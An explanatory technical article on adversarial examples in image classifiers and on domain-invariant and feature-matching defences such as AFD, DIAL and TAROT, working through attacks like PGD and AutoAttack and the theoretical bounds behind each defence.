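# Learning features that do not change under attack: domain-invariant and feature-distillation defences against adversarial examples

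## Adversarial examples, and why clean and attacked images can be treated as two domains

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them.

Domain-invariant defences treat clean images and attacked images as two different collections of data. An ordinary network does well on clean images and very badly on attacked ones. Machine learning already had methods, called domain adaptation, for training networks to work on two kinds of data. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD; Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) and *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (DIAL; Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) apply these methods to attacked images. Both train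 a network so that its features, the internal description on which it bases its answer, are the same whether or not the image has been attacked.

### A small change, spread over many pixels

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known demonstration, using a photograph of a panda. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the picture to introduce the subject.

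A threat model states which changes the attacker may make. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $y$, and a budget $\epsilon$. The attacker may choose any valid image $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon ,$$

and $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a class other than $y$. The subscript $p$ selects the way of measuring the change. The $L_0$ norm counts altered pixels, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Most of the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, use $L_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every colour value of every pixel up or down by at most 8 of those steps. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031, others simply as 8. The norm stands in for "a person would not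 notice", and it does so imperfectly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge for all three norms.

A linear classifier, the case from which Goodfellow and colleagues begin, shows why such a small change is enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A clean image of a cat scores +0.50. An attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96. The image now scores −0.46, so the classifier answers "dog". Random noise of the same size would typically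 shift the score by about 0.02, because its contributions mostly cancel.

In general the shift is $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ pixels whose weights have average magnitude $m$, so it grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

### Finding the attack, and training against it

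Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the quantity that training reduces) with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps of this kind, the standard attack:

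$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. The search starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and $\epsilon = 8$, and used 20 steps for their hardest test.

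Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum against the current network. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked copies, and the next batch needs new attacks. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say this typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

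It also lowers accuracy on clean images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had a clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test images classified correctly) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy (the share still classified correctly under a stated attack) was 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

The reliability of such a figure depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for their own network but much less well for some other defences.

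### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues studied the loss of clean accuracy. They split the error under attack into clean error, which the classifier makes even without an attack, and boundary error, which covers images that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can push across the decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. In their toy example, a line is cut into intervals of width $\epsilon$, with the two classes alternating. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no clean error, but an attacker can fool it at every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

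Their method, TRADES, therefore has one loss term for each part. In the form that later work mostly uses, and which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) spells out, the loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs. Cross-entropy, CE, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, measures how far two lists of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree. Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term with a general loss, called its weight $1/\lambda$, and noted that the two outputs may change places.

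The second term does not use the label $y$, so it penalises any difference between the clean and attacked outputs, whether or not the clean prediction was correct. The attack used in training tries to maximise the same difference. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

Raising the weight $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10, $\beta = 1$ gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under 20-step PGD, while $\beta = 6$ gave 84.92% and 56.61%. TRADES already encourages the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. Domain-invariant methods apply the same idea earlier in the network, to the features.

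### What the attacker can see

PGD as described is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the architecture and all the weights and so can compute gradients. A transfer attack doesn't need the target's gradients. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks that, and tries the resulting images on the target, which often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. Transfer attacks can be much weaker than white-box ones. Under seven-step PGD, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against a white-box attack, 64.2% against an attack transferred from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against one transferred from a copy trained only on clean images. A high score against transferred attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

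In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target model and uses its outputs to craft adversarial examples. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists two well-known query attacks. Square Attack uses the class scores to guide a random search, while HopSkipJump needs only the final decision, from which it estimates a direction towards the decision boundary. Because neither uses the model's gradients, both are useful against gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients uninformative but adversarial examples still exist.

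Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually shortened to CW, is white-box but turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that works, where PGD looks for the most damage within a fixed budget. With $Z$ for the logits (the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities) and $t$ for the wrong class that the attacker wants, the $L_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\right).$$

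With $\kappa = 0$, the usual setting, the second term is zero once class $t$ has the top score; with a larger $\kappa$, the network must misclassify the image more confidently before the term stops decreasing. A binary search sets the constant $c$. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test this defence, and it succeeded on every image.

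A C&W score in a results table means little without the attack's settings. Mądry and colleagues took only the margin between logits from the attack and maximised it with PGD within the usual perturbation budget. Their network kept 46.8% accuracy, close to its 45.8% under standard PGD. Zhang and colleagues report 81.24% accuracy for TRADES under an attack they label C&W, compared with 56.61% under PGD.

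Differences like these led Croce and Hein (2020) to propose AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, as the minimal test for any new defence. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all its scores by a constant. Such scaling can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

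An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters most when a defence stops one kind of attack but not others. On a network that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, FAB failed on every image, so accuracy stayed at its clean level of 79.28%. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES, so the original evaluations of both were fairly accurate.

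### The datasets

Five collections of images recur in the experiments.

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel is close to pure black or white, so the usual budget is much larger, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- SVHN: colour photographs of digits from house numbers, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size in 100 classes, with far fewer training images for each.
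- Tiny-ImageNet: a cut-down version of the large ImageNet collection with 200 classes. Bashivan and colleagues shrank its images to 32 × 32 to save computing time, and used a budget of about 4/255.

### Two domains

Bashivan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on clean CIFAR-10 images. It correctly classified 94.89% of the clean test images, but only 0.55% of the same images after a PGD attack. This drop resembles what can happen when a network is trained on one kind of data and tested on another, and domain-invariant defences treat it that way.

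These defences first split the network into a feature extractor $F$, which turns the image $x$ into a vector $z = F(x)$, and a classifier $C$, which turns $z$ into class scores. In the ResNet-18 of Bashivan and colleagues, $C$ is the last linear layer and $F$ is everything before it. Because $C$ receives only $z$, an attack on the image can change the class scores only by changing the features.

Here, a domain is a probability distribution over inputs. The natural domain is the distribution of clean images, and the adversarial domain is the distribution of the same images after an attack. $F$ maps each domain to a distribution of feature vectors. If these two distributions are the same, the features are domain-invariant.

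In a typical domain adaptation problem, an engineer has labelled street photographs taken by day (the source domain) and unlabelled ones taken at night (the target domain), and wants a classifier that works on both. Attacked images fit this pattern, with two exceptions that Bashivan and colleagues point out.

The night photographs stay the same throughout training, but adversarial images change because the attack computes them from the network's own gradients. When the weights change, the old images may no longer fool the network, while new ones will, so training has to regenerate the adversarial domain at every step. A match between the clean and adversarial feature distributions holds only for the network and attack that produced the adversarial images, and a different attack at test time produces a different domain.

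The labels are the other exception. Nobody has labelled the night photographs, but each attacked image keeps the label of the clean image it was made from, since an attacked cat is still a cat. The two images also form an exact pair, which night photographs lack. This makes the problem easier, but it also raises the question of why we shouldn't just train on the labelled attacked images, which is adversarial training. Bashivan and colleagues grant that this would intuitively be the best way to improve accuracy on attacked images. But they argue that PGD finds only approximately the worst images, so a network can do well on the attacks it was trained on and still fail on stronger ones. Whether matching features closes that gap is both a theoretical and an empirical question.

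Several methods can produce such features. The simplest adds to the loss a fixed measure of the distance between the features of clean and attacked images. This needs no extra network, but someone has to decide in advance which differences count. A domain discriminator learns those differences instead. It is an auxiliary network trained to tell from $z$ whether an image was attacked, while the feature extractor is trained to make it fail. DIAL does this with gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the extractor. Feature distillation trains the network to reproduce chosen features of another network, the teacher. It needs no discriminator, but it depends on having a teacher whose features are worth copying. Explicit disentanglement requires only some of the features to be invariant. It trains separate outputs for robust features, which still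 predict the class under attack, and non-robust features, which predict it only on clean images.

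## What invariance between clean and attacked features can and cannot guarantee

AFD and DIAL each come with a theorem as well as a training method. Bashivan and colleagues take AFD's theorem from a 2010 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which limits a classifier's error in a target domain, given its error in a source domain and a distance between the two domains. With clean images as the source and attacked images as the target, this becomes a limit on adversarial error, the share of attacked images the classifier gets wrong. The theorem is correct, but it contains a constant that can be large enough to make the limit useless, and matching the two feature distributions does nothing to keep that constant small.

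### The bound behind AFD

Fix a feature extractor, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the distributions of feature vectors that it produces from clean and from attacked images. Let $R_{\text{nat}}(C)$ and $R_{\text{adv}}(C)$ be the error of the classifier $C$ on each. Then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(C) \;\le\; R_{\text{nat}}(C) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D, D') + c .$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers from which training picks $C$. In AFD, these are all possible settings of the last linear layer. The constant $c$ is the smallest sum of clean and adversarial error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach on these features.

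To get the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and mark the region of feature space where they disagree. $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ is the collection of all such regions, and the divergence is twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one of them:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D, D') = 2 \sup_{A \in \mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} \left| P_{D}(A) - P_{D'}(A) \right| .$$

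It runs from 0 to 2.

Regions of disagreement appear here because the proof compares $C$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves the total error $c$. If $C$ gets an attacked image wrong, then either $C$ disagrees with $h^*$ there or $h^*$ is wrong too, so $R_{\text{adv}}(C)$ is at most the rate of disagreement on attacked images plus $R_{\text{adv}}(h^*)$. The rate of disagreement on attacked images exceeds the rate on clean images by at most half the divergence. On clean images, the two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most $R_{\text{nat}}(C) + R_{\text{nat}}(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

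Nobody can check every region, so AFD uses its domain discriminator to estimate the divergence. Let $\alpha$ be the share of clean features the discriminator labels clean plus the share of attacked features it labels attacked. The divergence is at most $2\sup|\alpha - 1|$, where the supremum runs over all possible discriminators. With equally many clean and attacked images, $\alpha$ is twice the discriminator's accuracy. An accuracy of 50% gives an estimate of 0, 60% gives 0.4, 75% gives 1, and 100% gives 2.

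If the classifier gets 14% of clean images wrong and the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time, adversarial error is at most 34% plus $c$. If the discriminator is right 93% of the time, this limit rises to 100% even with $c = 0$.

The estimate also requires discriminators flexible enough to represent every region in $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$. AFD's discriminator has several layers and its classifier has only one, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

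### DIAL's version

Levi and colleagues adapt a different theorem. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a distance that works with any loss function, which they called the discrepancy. Write $\mathcal{L}_Q(f,g)$ for the expected loss between the outputs of two functions on inputs from a distribution $Q$. The discrepancy between two distributions is

$$\mathrm{disc}(Q_1, Q_2) = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \mathcal{L}_{Q_1}(h,h') - \mathcal{L}_{Q_2}(h,h') \right| .$$

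If the loss is simply 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, this equals half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. The two papers differ in how they handle the rest. With $f$ for the true label, $h^*_{\text{nat}}$ for the best classifier on clean images and $h^*_{\text{adv}}$ for the best on attacked ones, DIAL's bound is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(h, f) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(h^*_{\text{adv}}, f) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}(h, h^*_{\text{nat}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}(h^*_{\text{nat}}, h^*_{\text{adv}}) + \mathrm{disc}(D, D') .$$

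The first term is the lowest error that any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach under attack, and the second is how far $h$ is from the best clean classifier. The third, which Levi and colleagues call the trade-off error, is how often the best clean classifier and the best robust classifier disagree on clean images. This third term doesn't depend on which $h$ training produces.

This separates two things that $c$ combines. If a single classifier is best in both domains, the trade-off error is zero and this bound is at least as tight as Ben-David's, because whenever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also reports that the discrepancy bound can be tighter in some plausible cases.

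Levi and colleagues state their bound for distributions of images and assume that clean and attacked images share one labelling function. That assumption is safe for images, but it can fail for features, whose distributions DIAL's discriminator brings together. For example, the network may map clean images of cats and attacked images of dogs to the same feature vector.

### Identical distributions, opposite labels

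An extractor that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly invariant but useless. The clean error term in both bounds rules it out. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) proves that even invariance combined with low source error does not guarantee low target error.

Zero divergence between clean and attacked features does not guarantee that attacked images are classified correctly. Suppose half the images are cats and half are dogs, and the extractor outputs a single number. Clean cats get +1 and clean dogs get −1, and the attack swaps these values. Half the features in each domain are still +1 and half are −1, so no discriminator that sees only the feature can beat 50% accuracy, and the divergence is 0. Yet a classifier that answers "cat" for +1 is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one.

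Only four classifiers are possible on these features, and each has the same total error:

| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" for +1, "dog" for −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Dog" for +1, "cat" for −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always "dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

So $c = 1$, and AFD's bound becomes $1 \le 0 + 0 + 1$, which would hold for any classifier. In DIAL's bound, the trade-off error is 1 because the best clean classifier and the best robust classifier disagree on every image, and the other three terms are zero.

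The counterexample of Zhao and colleagues works the same way and also shows that making the features invariant can cause the damage. Their source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their target points between 1 and 2. Class 1 is the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so a classifier that predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. A feature map then adds 1 to source points and subtracts 1 from target points. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, but every position has one label in the source and the opposite label in the target. The map raises the constant from 0 to 1, so no classifier using these features can be accurate in both domains.

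Bashivan and colleagues describe $c$ as constant with respect to the classifier. That is true when the features and attacked images are fixed, but in AFD the extractor changes at every training step, and the attack changes with both the extractor and the classifier. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off in ordinary domain adaptation. The divergence is a maximum over classifiers and the constant is a minimum over them, so discarding information tends to lower the divergence and raise the constant.

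AFD discards a lot of information. On CIFAR-10, nine principal components account for more than 99% of the variance in its features. That isn't necessarily harmful, since nine dimensions are just enough to keep ten class centres equally far apart.

The derivation in AFD also excludes the swap, because it assumes that some function from features to labels is correct in both domains, and no such function exists in the swap. If one does exist and the two feature distributions are identical, every classifier has exactly the same error on clean and attacked images. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from the assumption, and low clean error and low divergence are not evidence that the assumption holds.

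Zhao and colleagues put this condition into the bound itself. Theirs replaces the constant with

$$\min\left\{ \mathbb{E}_{S}\,|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\,|f_S - f_T| \right\},$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the true labelling functions of the source and target. Applied to features, this measures how often the same vector has different labels in the two domains, and in the swap it is 1.

In ordinary domain adaptation nobody can measure this term, because the target has no labels. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that a learned representation can introduce an unobservable error, in which case the training objective gives no information about error on the target. In adversarial defence, attacked images do have labels, so a researcher can fit one classifier to clean and attacked features together and measure its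 total error. But these labels also make the bound less necessary, because it is easier to measure robust accuracy directly for any attack the researcher can run.

### Class proportions

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which applies when the classes are more common in one domain than in the other:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left( d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T) \right)^2 .$$

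The left side is the total error in the two domains. On the right, $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the domains, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is computed for both the labels $Y$ and the features $Z$. The bound holds when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. If 90% of source images are cats but only 10% of target images are, the label distance is about 0.73. With perfectly invariant features, the total error is then at least 0.27.

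They looked for this effect in digit recognition by training a domain-adversarial network to transfer between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a set of handwritten digits from the US postal service. Target accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations, then fell even as accuracy on the source training images kept improving. The digits differ in frequency across the three sets, as the theory requires.

Attacked images avoid this problem because each keeps the label of its original, so the class proportions are the same in both domains and the lower bound is 0. But the bound is also 0 in the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, where the total error is 1, so equal class proportions do not rule out the swap.

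### Giving the discriminator the class label

In the swap, clean cats are at +1 and attacked cats are at −1, so a discriminator given the class "cat" can always tell them apart. AFD gives its discriminator the true class along with the features, which protects it against the swap much better than the theorem its paper cites.

Let $\Delta_y$ be the largest difference, over all classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between the error on clean images of class $y$ and the error on attacked images of class $y$. If $p(y)$ is the proportion of images in that class, then averaging over the classes gives

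$$R_{\text{adv}}(C) \le R_{\text{nat}}(C) + \sum_y p(y)\,\Delta_y .$$

There is no constant left. If the features match within every class, adversarial error equals clean error, whatever the classifier.

DIAL's discriminator doesn't receive the class label. Instead, a separate loss term penalises either misclassification of attacked images or differences between the clean and attacked outputs, and either penalty would be large in a swap. AFD computes its classification loss on clean images only, so it would have no protection against a swap if its discriminator didn't receive the class label.

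Robustness also doesn't require clean and attacked features to match within each class. Suppose clean cats have a feature value of +2 and attacked cats +1, while clean dogs have −2 and attacked dogs −1. A classifier that uses the sign of the feature is right on every image. But the region between −1.5 and +1.5 contains all of the attacked features and none of the clean ones, so the divergence is at its maximum of 2 and the bound allows an error of 100%. AFD would train the extractor to remove this harmless difference.

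*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives examples from ordinary domain adaptation where removing differences between domains does harm. In one, matching the pooled features produces a classifier worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source would have worked. In another, matching features within each class excludes every useful representation, although leaving the inputs unchanged would have been enough. The domains in both examples differ in ways an attack need not reproduce, so the examples show how the method can fail but may not predict how AFD performs.

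### Does AFD minimise an upper bound?

Bashivan and colleagues use the theorem to argue that AFD should generalise better than adversarial training. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the true adversarial error, because PGD only approximates the worst case. They say that AFD minimises a conservative upper bound and is therefore more likely to withstand unseen attacks and stronger versions of familiar ones.

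"Adversarial Feature Desensitization" (AFD) correctly describes the error on PGD images in adversarial training as a lower bound on the true adversarial error. But AFD's attacked images also come from PGD, so its bound limits only the error on those images. Suppose PGD fools a network on 40% of images and the strongest possible attack fools it on 60%. A 50% limit on the PGD error would be valid but still below the true adversarial error.

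The estimate of the divergence is also too low, because the theorem requires the best possible discriminator and AFD uses the one it trained. If the best discriminator would reach 80% accuracy and the trained one reaches 60%, half the divergence is estimated at 0.2 when it could be as high as 0.6. This error is hard to detect because AFD trains the extractor to defeat that same discriminator. An accuracy of 50% can mean that the features match, or that the discriminator is too weak or too poorly trained to find the difference. Finally, AFD's objective has no term for $c$, so it is not an upper bound on adversarial error.

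AFD could still generalise better in practice, and Bashivan and colleagues report results that partly support this. On CIFAR-10, they scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The better of two AFD variants scored higher than adversarial training on all nine attacks. Under standard $L_\infty$ PGD, it scored 0.56 and adversarial training scored 0.28.

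Under AutoAttack, however, the scores were 0.24 and 0.22. At the usual budget, the same AFD network kept 59.38% accuracy under PGD but only 37.33% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training went from 40.07% to 36.14%. By the upper-bound argument, AFD's advantage should hold against stronger attacks, but it almost disappeared under AutoAttack, the strongest test in the paper.

The theorem is more informative when we use measured errors to put a lower bound on its other terms. This AFD network had an error of 14.05% on clean inputs and 62.67% under AutoAttack. The difference is 48.6 percentage points, so for features under AutoAttack, half the divergence plus the constant must be at least 0.486. Either the features were far from invariant, or no single classifier could have done well on both clean and attacked features.

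### Estimated divergence and the error gap

Bashivan and colleagues also tested whether the estimated divergence tracks the gap between adversarial and clean error. They kept the discriminator they had trained on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ PGD at a budget of 0.031, without retraining it, and attacked the images with PGD at other budgets and with other attacks at various strengths. For each combination, they used the discriminator's accuracy to estimate the divergence and plotted it against the error gap.

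The estimated distance and the gap rose together, including for attacks that AFD had not used in training. The paper concludes that the discriminator predicts the gap "with high accuracy", and that reducing the estimated distance can be an efficient way to make a model more robust.

A discriminator trained on PGD also detects other attacks more accurately than the 50% expected by chance, so those attacks must change features in at least some of the same ways as PGD does. That gives some reason to hope that invariance to PGD carries over to them.

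The correlation is weaker evidence for the second conclusion. A larger attack budget moves the features further, which makes clean and attacked features easier to tell apart, and it also causes more errors. Almost any measure of how far the features move would therefore rise with the gap, even if reducing that measure did not make the network more robust. Showing that it does would require comparing networks with different divergences under the same attack.

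The plot also does not test the bound, which is a theorem and sets only a maximum for the gap. The gap can be large even when the estimated divergence is small, if the constant is large or the discriminator misses the change. For a new attack, the old discriminator could give a low estimate because the attack moves the features in a direction that the discriminator was never trained to detect.

### Robustness on an unlabelled domain

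A harder problem combines both kinds of shift. An engineer has labelled images from one domain, such as product photographs, and unlabelled images from another, such as clip art, and wants a classifier that resists attacks on the clip art. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, derive a bound for this case. It starts from what they call robust disparity:

$$\mathrm{disp}^{\text{rob}}_{Q}(f', f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{ f'(x) \ne f(x') \} .$$

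One classifier, $f'$, labels the clean image. The disparity is the share of images for which an attacker can make the other classifier, $f$, give a different label. It needs no true labels. Their bound on robust error in the target domain $T$, given a source domain $S$, is

$$R^{\text{rob}}_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \sup_{f'}\left\{ \mathrm{disp}^{\text{rob}}_T(f', f) - \mathrm{disp}_S(f', f) \right\} + \lambda .$$

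The terms on the right use a margin version of each quantity, which also penalizes $f$ for a correct answer if the winning score is too close to the runner-up. Only the target disparity involves attacks. The source error is measured on clean images, so training doesn't have to attack source images. $\lambda$ is the lowest total *clean* error that one classifier can reach on both domains.

This changes how the bound treats the swap. Let the source and target both be the clean images of cats and dogs, so the attack is the only shift. One classifier is right on all of them, so $\lambda = 0$. Choose $f' = f$. The attack changes the answer on every image, so the robust disparity is 1 and the source disparity is 0. The bound still allows an error of 1, as it must, but the failure now appears in the discrepancy, which can be estimated, and the constant stays small. Robust disparity compares the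 answer for each image with the answer for its attacked copy, whereas AFD's theorem compares two pools of features.

TAROT uses PGD to approximate the maximum over attacks and an auxiliary classifier to approximate the supremum over $f'$. Both approximations can be too low. AFD's estimation has the same weakness.

The finite-sample version adds terms for sampling error and a term, $2\epsilon L_f/\rho$, for how sharply the network's scores change near a target image. Here $\rho$ is the margin and $L_f$ is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the scores to change in the image within the attack budget $\epsilon$. Yang and colleagues use this term to explain why robust domain adaptation works much better when it starts from an adversarially trained network, since adversarial training tends to lower $L_f$.

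The term also makes this version of the theorem less impressive, because it already limits how much any attack can reduce a margin. Adding it to the earlier margin bound for clean target images would therefore cover attacked images too, and the discrepancy in that simpler bound is never larger than the robust discrepancy.

Their other result concerns pseudo-labels, the labels that an ordinary domain-adaptation network (the teacher) assigns to the target images. Robust error is at most the teacher's error plus the robust disparity between the teacher and the new network. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of target images, and an attacker can make the new network depart from the teacher's label on 30%, robust error is at most 50%. Adversarial training on pseudo-labels reduces the disparity but cannot reduce the teacher's error, which is why TAROT adds the discrepancy between domains.

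TAROT's gain on the target domain was modest. On Office-Home, which has 15,588 images in four visual styles, TAROT averaged 46.80% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 44.38% for pseudo-labels alone. On VisDA2017, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, the two methods were nearly equal, at 37.77% and 37.83%.

The difference on the source domain was much larger. After adapting from art to real-world photographs, TAROT had 64.24% robust accuracy on the art images at an attack budget of 8/255, compared with 19.41% for the pseudo-label method. But unlike the pseudo-label method, TAROT also trains on the labelled art images, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from matching the domains.

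*DART* (2024) gave guarantees for robust error on an unlabelled target, along with a defence that works with standard domain-adaptation methods. It was published before TAROT, which Yang and colleagues believe is the first algorithm for robust domain adaptation with a theoretical basis. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025), which appeared six months after TAROT, again claims the first bound for the problem. Its method, also named DART, adapts a network to clean target images and then trains a robust network to reproduce the first one's features and predictions.

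## Aligning clean and attacked features with a fixed distance

The simplest invariance defences add a fixed distance between clean and attacked features to the training loss. Two well-known defences of this kind from 2018 did much worse in later tests. More recent work suggests that this is partly because of how the penalty interacts with the rest of training.

### Matching pairs and matching distributions

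A formula can compare each image with its own attacked copy, or it can compare the clean features as a group with the attacked features as a group. For $n$ images $x_i$ with attacked copies $x_i'$, the usual pairwise penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|F(x_i) - F(x_i')\| .$$

If the distance between clean and attacked features were zero for every attack within the budget, the classifier would assign the same class to each image and all its attacked copies, so robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy. In practice, training can only penalise the distance for copies found by the attack used in training.

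Matching clean and attacked features as groups is a weaker requirement than matching them image by image. In the earlier example, the attack swaps cats and dogs between +1 and −1. Clean and attacked features both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a penalty on differences in mean and variance is zero. The pairwise penalty is 2, because every image moves from one value to the other.

The pairwise penalty has its own weaknesses. If the extractor divides every feature by ten and the classifier multiplies its weights by ten, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by 90%. Normalising the features prevents this. Like AFD, the pairwise penalty also penalises harmless differences. It treats a move from +2 to +1 the same as a move from +0.5 to −0.5, even if only a change of sign causes an error.

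Bashivan and colleagues tried the pairwise penalty on MNIST, adding it to the ordinary classification loss. The network reached only about 80% robust accuracy and generalised weakly to stronger attacks and attacks not used in training. Their two AFD networks, which used a discriminator instead, reached 95.72% and 97.68% accuracy under PGD. Bashivan and colleagues suggest that directly forcing clean and attacked features together may not give the same kind of robustness.

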